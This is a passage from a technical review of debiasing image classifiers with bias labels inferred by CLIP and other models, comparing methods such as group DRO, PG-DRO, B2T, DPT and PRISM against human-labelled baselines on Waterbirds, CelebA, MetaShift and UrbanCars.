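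$$\hat L_{\min}=\pi L_{\min}+(1-\pi)L_{\mathrm{maj}}$$

The rest of the class also contains some minority images, namely those that the labeller missed. If their share there is $\nu$, the difference between the two inferred losses is

$$\hat L_{\min}-\hat L_{\mathrm{maj}}=(\pi-\nu)\,(L_{\min}-L_{\mathrm{maj}}),\qquad \nu=\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Group DRO works only with the inferred losses, so $\pi-\nu$ is the part of the true gap that it can act on.

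| Labeller | $\pi$ | $\nu$ | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, waterbirds | 72% | 0.9% | 71% |
| CLIP, landbirds | 63% | 0.6% | 63% |
| Weak labeller | 7% | 3.4% | 4% |
| Coin toss | 5% | 5% | 0% |

For example, if the two groups' true average losses were 1.0 and 0.1 (invented figures), the estimates for waterbirds would be 0.75 and 0.11 with CLIP's labels, and 0.17 and 0.13 with the weak labeller's. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, both inferred groups would have the same average loss as the whole class, apart from chance differences between small groups. Group DRO could then only balance one class against the other. Within each class, every image would count about equally, as in ERM, apart from the effect of those chance differences. PG-DRO's soft labels enter the group loss in the same way, with fractions of images in place of whole ones.

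Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove a similar result for two simpler remedies. Downsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, and upweighting gives images in small groups more weight. They assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the attribute labels is flipped at random. If each of the two minority groups makes up a share $m$ of the data, its true share after downsampling is

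$$m'=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m}{4m_\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon\,m}{4\left(\tfrac12-m_\varepsilon\right)},\qquad m_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12-m\right)$$

where $m_\varepsilon$ is the share that the group appears to have. With $m=2.5\%$, roughly the situation in Waterbirds if the two classes were equally large, $m'$ is the intended 25% without noise. It drops to 12.6% at 5% noise, 8.2% at 10% and 4.7% at 20%, and at 50% it is back at 2.5%, where it started. Stromberg and colleagues show that worst-group accuracy falls steadily with the noise until it equals that of ERM.

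Their proof covers an idealised case with two classes of equal size, two equally small minority groups, features that have the same symmetric distribution around each group's average, and unlimited data. In their experiments on CelebA, once the noise reached 10%, both remedies did worse than a method that uses no attribute labels. Noise made little difference on Waterbirds because they retrained on part of the validation set, where each kind of bird is already split evenly between backgrounds.

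Group DRO seems to tolerate impure groups better. Ghosal and Li ran it on Waterbirds with five sets of labels, from CLIP and from the trained labellers described earlier. The purity of the inferred groups ranged from 35% to 72% for waterbirds on land and from 23% to 63% for landbirds on water, but worst-group accuracy stayed between 87.1% and 89.0%, far above the 63.2% they list for ERM. CLIP's labels were the purest and gave 87.6%. The best result came from a labeller with purities of 58% and 49%, which missed fewer minority images. Even a purity of 23% is nearly five times that of a random selection, and group DRO can keep raising the weight of a group for as long as its loss stays high. At a purity of 7%, much less of that added weight would go to minority images.

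### A meaningless keyword

Kim and colleagues, who developed B2T, argue that a useless keyword does no harm because it only splits the images into random subsets. They tested this on CelebA by adding the keyword "face", which fits nearly every picture, to the useful keyword "man". Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with "man" alone and 90.0% with both.

That agrees with the formulas, since dividing a group at random leaves the expected loss of each part unchanged. But Kim and colleagues never tried "face" without "man". A random split used alone should bring accuracy down to about the level of ERM, so the experiment shows only that a meaningless keyword is harmless when added to a good one. Even then, it could do harm in a small dataset. CelebA has 1,387 blond men, whereas two such keywords would split the 56 waterbirds on land into groups of about 14, which a network could easily memorise. The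 standard deviation across runs did rise in the CelebA test, from 0.3 to 1.0 points.

### Errors that follow the class

Random errors put majority images into the minority group, while a labeller that shares the classifier's shortcut leaves minority images out of it. In the extreme case, a labeller that goes only by the type of bird labels 95% of the training images correctly but leaves both minority groups empty, so group DRO has only the two classes to balance. Labelling by coin toss is right half the time and has the same result. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, which can discard real features if its split depends only on the class.

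CLIP makes errors of both kinds, since its accuracy on each background depends on the bird in the image. It mislabels the background of about 3.0% of the training images. If those errors were spread at random, it would find 97% of the waterbirds on land instead of 84%, and both minority groups would have a purity of 63%. The bird's influence therefore makes one of CLIP's minority groups purer, and both less complete, than random errors would.

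Whether missing minority images or wrongly adding majority images does more harm depends on which images are affected. If the labeller misses a random sixth of the waterbirds on land, the other 47 can still represent the group, and the main harm is that the group is slightly smaller. Wrongly adding a sixth of the waterbirds on water would be far worse, since about 176 of them would join those 47. Missed images do serious harm when the labeller finds very few minority images, or when the missed ones share a feature that the rest lack. For example, if CLIP labels a waterbird on land as being on water because it associates the bird's plumage with the sea, that species might hardly appear in the inferred group.

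Errors that aren't random can also be harmless. In Zhang and Chunara's test on CelebA, the classifier already got the hair colour right for most of the blond men whom vision-language models misclassified as women. Han and Zou even report that GIC's labels sometimes gave a higher worst-group accuracy than the true labels. They found that GIC tends to group similar-looking images that human labels separate, which helped when they combined GIC with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images.

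### Guarantees for noisy groups

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the errors arise. They studied fairness rules, such as equal rates of positive predictions for every group, but the same argument applies to error rates:

$$\mathrm{err}_g\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_g+\mathrm{TV}(P_g,\hat P_g)$$

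Here $\mathrm{err}_g$ is the classifier's error rate on the true group and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_g$ is its error rate on the inferred one. The last term is the total variation distance between the images in the two groups, which is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a fixed training set in which the inferred group is larger than the true one, this distance is one minus the purity. With CLIP's labels, the training error on the true waterbirds on land can be at most 28 percentage points higher than on the inferred group. For landbirds on water, the limit is 37 points. With the weak labeller it is 93 points, which is too loose to be useful.

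Without true labels, this distance is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues prove that if the inferred group is the same size as the true one, the distance can't exceed the labeller's error rate in the true group, which is easier to estimate. CLIP's labels don't meet this condition. Its group of waterbirds on land is 16% too large, and its group of landbirds on water is 40% too large. Its error rates in the two true groups, 16% and 11%, are well below the distances of 28% and 37%. Wang and colleagues also propose training methods that allow for the noise, one of which uses error rates estimated from a small set with both true and inferred labels. A user of CLIP could estimate these rates by checking a sample of images by hand.

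Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, deal with group DRO directly. They train a group predictor on a few human labels, use it to label the remaining images, and run group DRO on the result. If the predictor's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, then with high probability

$$R(\hat\theta)\ \le\ R^{*}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $R(\hat\theta)$ is the worst-group loss of the trained classifier on new data, $R^{*}$ the lowest worst-group loss possible for that type of classifier, $q$ the share of the rarest group and $n$ the number of training images. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The loss has to be bounded and must not change abruptly, but the theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of the images.

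The term $r/q$ reflects the same problem as purity, which is that even a small share of all images can outnumber a rare group. For CLIP on Waterbirds, $r$ is 16.1% and $q$ is 1.2%, so $r/q$ is about 14. Unless the hidden constants are tiny, the bound is far too high to be useful. Reducing $r/q$ to 0.1 would require the labeller to mislabel no more than about one image in 850 in any group.

Results in practice are much better than this. On a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Sohoni and colleagues' predictor correctly labelled only 68% of the images in its worst group. The final classifier still reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 97.0% for group DRO with true labels and 88.4% for ERM.

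They offer an explanation in a second guarantee: the worst-group loss is no higher than ERM's, apart from sampling error, if the labelling errors are random within each true group. More exactly, for every classifier that training could produce, the loss on an image must be unrelated to its inferred group once the true group is known. Sohoni and colleagues call this assumption very strong. It allows error rates to differ between groups, so CLIP's higher error rate for waterbirds on land doesn't in itself violate it. But it rules out errors that fall mainly on easy images or mainly on hard ones. The labels for Zhang and Chunara's blond men clearly violate it, because the mislabelled men had a far lower loss than the rest. CLIP's labels for Waterbirds probably do too, if many of the errors are on backgrounds that show both land and water, since such backgrounds should mislead the classifier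 less.

To test how much the pattern of label errors matters, Sohoni and colleagues randomly flipped the true group labels until they had the same error rates as the predicted ones. Group DRO did about equally well with both sets of labels in most settings, so the pattern of their predictor's errors made little difference there. The exception was a dataset of handwritten digits, where the predicted labels were worse when the predictor had few human labels to learn from. CLIP has never seen the training set's group labels, so its errors could follow a different pattern, but anyone with a benchmark that has group labels could run the same comparison.

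These guarantees don't cover the choice of settings, for which Stromberg and colleagues assume a small set with correct labels. If a model labels the validation images as well, purity affects the measured accuracy just as it affects the loss. For example, suppose a classifier is right for 98% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the validation set is as skewed as the Waterbirds training set. Its accuracy on the inferred waterbirds on land would appear to be 49% with CLIP's labels and 93% with the weak labeller's. In the second case, the user would have no reason to suspect a problem. The actual Waterbirds validation set avoids this because it is balanced, so CLIP's labels would have a purity of about 98% there. In most fields nobody can build a balanced set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared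 debiasing methods on small datasets whose validation images were as skewed as the training images. They found that the shortage of minority images made the choice of settings unreliable.

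## Benchmark comparisons with human-annotated methods

On Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, classifiers trained with bias labels from CLIP usually come within one or two points of the worst-group accuracy of those trained with human-annotated bias labels. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

Comparisons between human and model-made labels have to stay within one paper, because the human-label baseline varies between papers. Group DRO with human labels scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA in Ghosal and Li's experiments, and 89.9% and 90.0% in Kim and colleagues'. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% and 88.9%, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6% and 89.3%. The baseline scores vary by 1.5 points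 on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, more than most of the gaps between human and model-made labels.

### PG-DRO, B2T and DPT

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread over random seeds where the paper gives one. The human-label column shows results for group DRO. The column without group labels shows results for ERM in the PG-DRO and B2T rows, and for ordinary prompt learning in the DPT rows. The DPT rows use CLIP's large ViT-L/14 network.

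| Method | Dataset | No group labels | Labels from CLIP | Human labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO | Waterbirds | 63.2 | 89.4 ± 0.6 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | −1.3 |
| B2T | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.7 ± 0.3 | 89.9 ± 1.3 | +0.8 |
| DPT | Waterbirds | 58.4 | 86.5 | 87.4 | −0.9 |
| PG-DRO | CelebA | 47.2 | 88.8 ± 0.9 | 88.7 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |
| B2T | CelebA | 47.7 | 90.4 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 1.5 | +0.4 |
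| DPT | CelebA | 23.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 | −0.5 |
| DPT | MetaShift | 90.8 | 93.8 | 92.8 | +1.0 |

Only PG-DRO's deficit on Waterbirds exceeds the reported spread. If both averages come from three runs, the standard error of their difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two spreads. For PG-DRO on Waterbirds this gives 0.62 points, so the gap of 1.3 is about 2.1 standard errors. With so few runs, a conventional significance test would require about 2.8. B2T's leads are 1.0 standard errors on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, which is what chance alone would often produce. Jiang and colleagues averaged three runs for DPT but gave no spread. If DPT varies about as much as the other two methods, its differences are also within the noise.

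The spreads are rough estimates. Kim and colleagues list 90.4% twice for B2T on CelebA with the keyword "man", once with a spread of 0.9 and once with 0.3. The test groups are also small. The CelebA scores in these papers are consistent with a worst group of 180 test images, where one image changes accuracy by about 0.6 points. B2T's lead on CelebA amounts to less than one image per run.

Part of PG-DRO's score comes from its use of probabilities. When Ghosal and Li ran ordinary group DRO on CLIP's hard labels, it reached 87.6% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, 3.1 and 0.9 points below the scores with human labels. They did not report the spread for these runs, but a gap of 3.1 points would be about four standard errors if the runs varied as much as those with human labels. So using CLIP's labels lowered the score on Waterbirds, and using probabilities recovered more than half of the loss.

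### MetaShift with a shrinking minority

Kim and colleagues also tested B2T on MetaShift, where they could control how rare the minority groups were. B2T found outdoor keywords such as "street" and "parked" for cats and indoor ones such as "room" and "sleeping" for dogs. The table shows worst-group accuracy at three minority-group shares for the cat-versus-dog task and a ten-class version.

| Training | 2 classes, 12% | 2 classes, 6% | 2 classes, 1% | 10 classes, 12% | 10 classes, 6% | 10 classes, 1% |
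|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 47.9 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, B2T labels | 74.5 | 69.9 | 51.6 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| Group DRO, human labels | 77.8 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 66.3 |

With two classes, B2T's labels gave 88% of the improvement from human labels when the minority share was 12%, 97% when it was 6% and 94% when it was 1%. The shortage of minority images did far more harm than errors in the labels. Reducing the minority share from 12% to 1% lowered scores by 25 points with human labels and 23 with B2T's, while the choice of labels never changed scores by more than 3.2 points.

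Kim and colleagues report no measure of spread for these results. The two-class scores are all multiples of 1/432, which is consistent with averaging three runs on a group of 144 test images. If so, the largest gap is about five images per run, and the other two are one or two images each. These gaps are too small to show whether B2T's labels get worse as the minority shrinks. With ten classes, neither kind of label helped much. Human labels improved on ERM by 0.2 to 3.7 points, and B2T's labels by 1.5 to 2.3.

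### DPT on other networks

Jiang and colleagues repeated their comparison with three more versions of CLIP, BLIP, and ALIGN, a similar model from Google. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, first for DPT and then for group DRO with human labels. Both methods learned only the prompt.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.5 / 87.4 | 88.4 / 88.9 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
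| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 81.6 / 80.8 | 91.0 / 91.1 | 87.7 / 84.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 81.2 / 83.7 | 90.0 / 88.5 | 87.7 / 86.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 82.4 / 84.4 | 90.7 / 90.6 | 90.8 / 89.2 |
| BLIP | 83.1 / 80.1 | 90.8 / 91.6 | 90.8 / 90.8 |
| ALIGN | 76.7 / 66.5 | 87.8 / 88.9 | 84.6 / 66.5 |

The last figure is almost certainly a copying error, since group DRO's worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and the gap between them are identical for ALIGN on Waterbirds and on MetaShift. Without that figure, DPT is ahead in nine comparisons, behind in seven and level in one. The results vary most on Waterbirds, from 2.5 points behind group DRO to 10.2 points ahead. The large lead with ALIGN is probably due more to group DRO training badly on that model than to the labels.

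With CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, DPT had an average accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.2% for group DRO, a drawback that worst-group accuracy doesn't show. With ViT-L/14 on the same dataset, two methods that use human labels only for validation scored 86.9% and 88.2%, against 86.5% for DPT, although Jiang and colleagues write that DPT clearly outperforms such methods.

DPT also scores several points lower on Waterbirds than classifiers whose whole image network was trained. CLIP's labels can explain little of this gap, because group DRO with human labels reached only 87.4% when it also trained only the prompt.

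### Changing only the labels

DPT and group DRO weight the groups differently, so the comparison above mixes the effect of the labels with that of the weighting. Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by running DPT's algorithm with four sets of labels and the same settings. This is the best-controlled test available of how much performance is lost by using CLIP's labels.

| Source of the labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
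|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of features | 47.8 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Classifier's mistakes | 63.2 | 55.6 | 91.6 |
| CLIP with prompts | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| Recorded labels | 87.1 | 88.3 | 92.3 |

On Waterbirds, CLIP mislabelled 28% of the images in the group it handled worst, but the resulting classifier scored only 0.6 points lower than one trained with human annotations. On CelebA, the two scores are practically equal. Label quality does matter on both datasets, since poor labels lowered worst-group accuracy by up to 39 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA.

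On MetaShift, by contrast, cluster labels that were right for only 13.3% of the images in their worst group led to the same 92.3% score as the recorded labels. Ordinary prompt learning already scored 90.8%, so there was little left to correct. Most of the MetaShift scores correspond to whole numbers of images out of 65, which suggests that CLIP's 1.5-point lead over the recorded labels amounts to a single test image. With this network, MetaShift scores hardly differ between good and bad labels. The benchmark was much harder for B2T, whose ERM classifier got only half of the worst group right at a minority share of 12%.

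### Whether noise in the human labels explains B2T's lead

Kim and colleagues suggest that B2T beats group DRO with human labels because the human labels are noisy. But the lead is small enough to be due to chance, and the explanation fits poorly with what is known about the labels.

The background labels in Waterbirds come from the construction of the dataset, so they contain no errors from annotators' inattention. An earlier version of the B2T paper, *Bias-to-Text* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), compares B2T's labels with the recorded ones. Of the images that B2T assigned to the minority, 66% were recorded as minority images (precision), and B2T found 88% of all recorded minority images (recall). If the figures cover both minority groups in the training set, B2T found about 211 of the 240 minority images, missed 29 and added 109 others. Noise could explain the lead only if a large share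 of these 138 disagreements were errors in the recorded labels. Kim and colleagues don't report inspecting the images to check this.

Ghosal and Li's accuracies for CLIP on Waterbirds imply a precision of 65% and a recall of 88%, almost the same as for B2T. Yet in their experiment, group DRO scored 3.1 points lower with CLIP's labels than with human labels, while in Kim and colleagues' experiment it scored 0.8 points higher with B2T's labels than with human labels. The difference is more likely to come from the training runs, the choice of settings or the particular images that each labeller got wrong than from the overall quality of the labels.

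CelebA's human labels are more questionable, since its annotators made many mistakes on other attributes. For gender, however, B2T's labels had 96% precision and 95% recall. The two sets of labels agree so closely that neither could have much advantage, and the scores differ by only 0.4 points. Jiang and colleagues' label swap doesn't support the noise explanation either. If human labels were generally worse, CLIP's labels should have done better on all three datasets, but they did slightly worse on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA.

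The same comparison in *Bias-to-Text* shows how much B2T's labels depend on good keywords. When prompted with the plain group names "land" and "water", CLIP reached only 25% precision and 59% recall on Waterbirds. Ghosal and Li got far better labels from simple prompts, so the wording and the CLIP version probably also matter.

### Human labels for validation

A method that trains on model-generated labels can still depend on human labels to choose its settings, as *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) points out for JTT. The three methods compared here differ in how clearly they avoid this dependence.

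**B2T.** Kim and colleagues tried up to eight combinations of settings and reported test accuracy at the training round with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, with 300 rounds per run, they were choosing among up to 2,400 versions of the classifier. They don't say whose labels defined the validation groups, and the true-label column in their results covers only training. They probably used human labels, because they followed the procedure of Sagawa and colleagues, who used human labels for validation.

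**PG-DRO.** Ghosal and Li also chose their models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, from up to 54 combinations of settings. They state that their default version uses human labels for validation. For the version with CLIP, they list the group labels used as "None". If that covers validation, CLIP must have labelled the validation images too, but they don't say so.

Jiang and colleagues mark DPT as using no annotation for training or validation, and in the label swap they changed the labels of both sets together. DPT is therefore the only one of the three methods with a clearly stated comparison free of human bias labels. Such labels may still have helped indirectly, because the recommended values of $\eta$, from 5 to 10, were chosen for working well on the same three benchmarks, where true labels were available to measure success.

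If B2T did use human validation labels, it saved less work than a reader would assume from its scores. Someone would still have to label 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, which is 80% and 89% fewer than in the training and validation sets combined.

Replacing the human validation labels with CLIP's would probably have changed the results little on these benchmarks, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced and CLIP's gender labels on CelebA are nearly as good as human ones. None of the three papers tests the harder case of a new dataset with a skewed validation set and a less familiar attribute.

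Other researchers have set out to remove the need for human validation labels, mostly without using text. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst-performing cluster. This was effective on the paper's three image datasets. *ExMap* (2024) infers pseudo-labels from heatmaps of the image regions that a classifier relies on, so methods that normally need human validation labels can run without them.

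Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) used information about the bias from models trained on unlabeled images in both the training loss and the validation measure. They reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds, and report that their method matches or beats leading methods that validate with human bias labels. This result is encouraging for CLIP's labels because it shows that a validation measure based on inferred bias information can be good enough to choose a model.

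Some papers now treat this stricter setting as a separate category. Li, Liu and Hu (2023) distinguish between having group labels for a small validation set and having none at all, and *FairDropout* (2025) compares methods when the groups are unknown in both training and validation. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) goes further by replacing training images with text, and needs only the class names and information about the bias.

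### The March 2026 comparison

In March 2026, Lian, Hu and colleagues reported in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that methods using data with annotated attributes had no systematic advantage over methods that don't use such data. This resembles the results above, but they studied a different task. PG-DRO and B2T train a new image classifier, and DPT trains new prompts for CLIP on labelled images of the classes. Lian and colleagues corrected CLIP's own vectors and then used CLIP directly to classify or retrieve images.

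They also measured something else. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of one group, whereas they looked at how far apart the groups are. For each class, they calculated the share of its images that CLIP recognises in each demographic group, averaged the differences over all pairs of groups, and took the class with the largest result:

$$\Delta=\max_{k}\ \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left|p_a^k-p_b^k\right|$$

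Here $m$ is the number of demographic groups and $p_a^k$ is the share of images from class $k$ and group $a$ that CLIP classifies correctly. A lower value means a fairer model, but a model that does equally badly for every group would score zero, the best possible value. Lian and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

The table shows their classification results with CLIP ViT-L/14. The CelebA task is again to classify blond hair, with four groups defined by gender and age. FACET contains whole-body pictures of people, and the attribute is gender.

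| Method | Annotated attributes | CelebA gap | CelebA F1 | FACET gap | FACET F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | No | 45.0 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 70.8 |
| SFID | Yes | 41.6 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 69.2 |
| FairerCLIP | Yes | 41.4 | 53.1 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| PRISM | No | 40.6 | 52.9 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| PRISM-mini | No | 40.8 | 50.4 | 49.2 | 69.2 |
| ROBOSHOT | No | 40.0 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| Orth-Proj | No | 42.1 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 68.6 |
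| Orth-Cali | No | 42.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 69.3 |
| Lian and colleagues' method | No | 40.1 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 70.7 |

The two methods that use annotated attributes rank in the middle on both datasets, so annotation gave no advantage in this comparison. But all the methods left most of the bias in place. The best one narrowed the gap on CelebA from 45.0 to 40.0 points.

The annotated methods differ in which images their labels describe. Group DRO uses labels for the images on which the classifier trains, while SFID and FairerCLIP learned their corrections from a separate collection of face portraits. Lian and colleagues attribute the weak results of SFID and FairerCLIP on whole-body pictures to this mismatch. Labels for whole-body pictures might have helped more.

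The results for retrieval are less favourable to methods without annotation. CLIP searches a collection for images that match a phrase, and the score measures how strongly the first 1,000 results over-represent one group, so lower is better. On the photograph collection Flickr30K, unchanged CLIP scored 20.3. Four methods that use annotated attributes scored between 11.7 and 13.6, while Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali, which don't use them, scored 14.1 and 14.3. Among the methods without annotation, only Lian and colleagues' own, at 11.8, came close to the best annotated method. Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali correct only the text vectors, and this, rather than the lack of annotation, may be why they scored worse.

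### Familiar images

The small gaps on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift were measured on pictures of birds, celebrities and pets, which are common among the 400 million captioned images in CLIP's training set. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CLIP ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 82.9% on CelebA and 90.8% on MetaShift without further training. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 43.2%, but it was worse at identifying the birds than the backgrounds, which it could still label well enough for debiasing.

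These benchmarks don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose if CLIP had rarely seen the attribute or the words for it, as with a marker on a mammogram.

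## Tests with several shortcuts, and methods that use no text

Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift each have one annotated bias attribute, but a dataset collected in practice may contain several. UrbanCars, which Zhiheng Li and colleagues published in 2023, has two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each artificial picture combines a car with a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant for the city or a cow for the country.

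In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. Sarridis and colleagues, who developed MAVias, report that both shortcuts match in 3,610 of the 4,000 city-car pictures, only the background matches in 190, only the object matches in another 190, and neither matches in 10. The smallest group is therefore 0.25% of the city cars, whereas waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds.

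Labelling errors do more damage in such a small group. Suppose a labeller gets each attribute right for 95% of the images, and its errors are independent. With one shortcut, the inferred minority group would be 50% pure. With two, the labeller would put about 36 images into the group where neither shortcut matches, but only 9 of them would belong there, making it 25% pure.

### Correcting one of two shortcuts

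Li and colleagues found that correcting one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another, and named the effect after the game Whac-A-Mole. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens in a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength $s=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, where $u$ is the share of training images in which it matches the class. The classifier gets a test group right if

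$$M=s_{\mathrm{car}}+\sum_{j\ \mathrm{matches}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \mathrm{conflicts}}s_j>0$$

where $s_{\mathrm{car}}$ is the strength of the car's own features and the sums run over the shortcuts that nobody has corrected. Correcting a shortcut means breaking its correlation with the class in the training data, which removes its term. Alavi does this by editing images, but balancing the data with pseudo-bias labels would remove the same term.

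In UrbanCars each shortcut has a strength of $\ln 19\approx 2.94$. If the car's own features matched the class in 90% of the images (an invented figure), their strength would be 2.20, and $M$ would take these values:

| Test group | Nothing corrected | Object corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
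| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both shortcuts conflict | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Before any correction, the classifier gets a city car on a farm track right if there is a hydrant next to it, because the hydrant offsets the misleading background. Correcting only for objects like the hydrant removes this effect, so the classifier gets the picture wrong. Alavi proves that the worst group can't get worse in this model, but other groups can. A user who has labels only for the object wouldn't notice, because those labels don't separate the groups that got worse.

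In simulations, the rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall for 99.4% of the changes. The effect was weaker when the correction was incomplete. With only half of the training inputs edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### PRISM on UrbanCars

PRISM is a method for correcting CLIP's vectors with attributes that a language model proposes. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, give the language model only the class names and ask what might be spuriously correlated with them. The language model then writes a scene description for every combination of class and attribute value. From these descriptions, without any images, PRISM learns a projection of CLIP's space that minimises, apart from constants,

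$$\sum_{y=y',\ a\neq a'}\left(1-u_{a,y}^{\top}u_{a',y'}\right)+\sum_{a=a',\ y\neq y'}\max\left(0,\ u_{a,y}^{\top}u_{a',y'}-m\right)$$

Here $u_{a,y}$ is the projected vector for class $y$ with attribute value $a$, and $m$ is a margin. The first sum pulls together descriptions of the same class in different settings, and the second pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same setting. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, involves no training and removes every direction that corresponds to a proposed attribute.

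In October 2026, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues tested such methods on UrbanCars in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They classified the corrected vectors in two ways, by comparing them with class prompts and by training a linear classifier on them. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group in which both shortcuts conflict with the class.

| Method | Source of the attributes | Class prompts | Linear classifier |
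|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | None | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | Language model | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| PRISM | True attributes | 30.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini | True attributes | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| ROBOSHOT | Language model | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| FairerCLIP | A person | 58.1 | 8.1 |

These scores are consistent with a test group of 62 images, so the linear classifier classified 24 correctly with unaltered features and two after PRISM's correction. Even with the true attributes, it classified only 11 correctly.

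Mertia and colleagues conclude that knowing the attributes is necessary for these methods but not sufficient. That holds for PRISM with a linear classifier. But Molahasani and colleagues designed PRISM for use with class prompts, and there it did far better than unchanged CLIP when given the true attributes. FairerCLIP reached 58.1% with class prompts, compared with 38.7% for the uncorrected linear classifier. With a linear classifier, FairerCLIP reached only 8.1%, but its overall accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so something other than the shortcuts probably went wrong in that run.

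### Wrong attributes and overlapping directions

Mertia and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a language model proposes attributes that go together in the real world, so it can't propose a shortcut that somebody created by editing images. The improvement with the true attributes confirms that the proposals were part of the problem, but it is less clear that the language model missed the inserted object in particular. With its proposals, PRISM's linear classifier did about equally badly when the background conflicted (32.3%) and when the object did (33.1%), and the true attributes improved both, to 49.2% and 45.2%. Cows are also a fairly obvious object to propose for the countryside. The explanation would be more convincing for an arbitrary shortcut, such as the coloured boxes in LADDER's test.

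The other explanation concerns the removal itself. In CLIP's space, the text directions for the background and the object have a cosine similarity of 0.58. If a method removes only the background direction, the part of the object direction at right angles to it remains, and its length is

$$\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx 0.81$$

of the original. The classifier can then rely on this remainder. But PRISM-mini removes all the directions it receives at once, however much they overlap, and it still scored only 21.0% with the true attributes. It must also have removed information about the class, which Mertia and colleagues suggest as well. This is plausible in UrbanCars, where "city" and "country" describe the cars as well as their surroundings. Overall accuracy fell too, from 83.9% to 76.6%. (The main results list the baseline as 81.2%, but the gap of 45.2 points to its worst group that Mertia and colleagues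 report fits only the 83.9% in their supplement.)

Pseudo-bias labels can cover the wrong attributes if a language model guesses the attributes from the class names or a task description alone, as in C2B. The risk is smaller if the attribute names come from the images, as in B2T, LADDER and MAVias, or from a person who has looked at the images. Removing directions does damage only in methods that edit vectors, such as PRISM, ROBOSHOT and TIE*. Group DRO avoids this damage because it only reweights the images, but the overlap between class and attribute could still cause wrong labels, for example if CLIP labels the background as countryside when a cow stands on a city street.

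### MAVias and human labels on UrbanCars

MAVias, which uses each image's tags in place of a group label, provides the closest comparison with human labels when there are two shortcuts at once. The table, from Sarridis and colleagues, first gives the accuracy when the groups appear in the same proportions as in training, then how many points it drops when the background, the object or both conflict with the class.

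| Method | Human bias labels | Accuracy | Drop, background | Drop, object | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Yes | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
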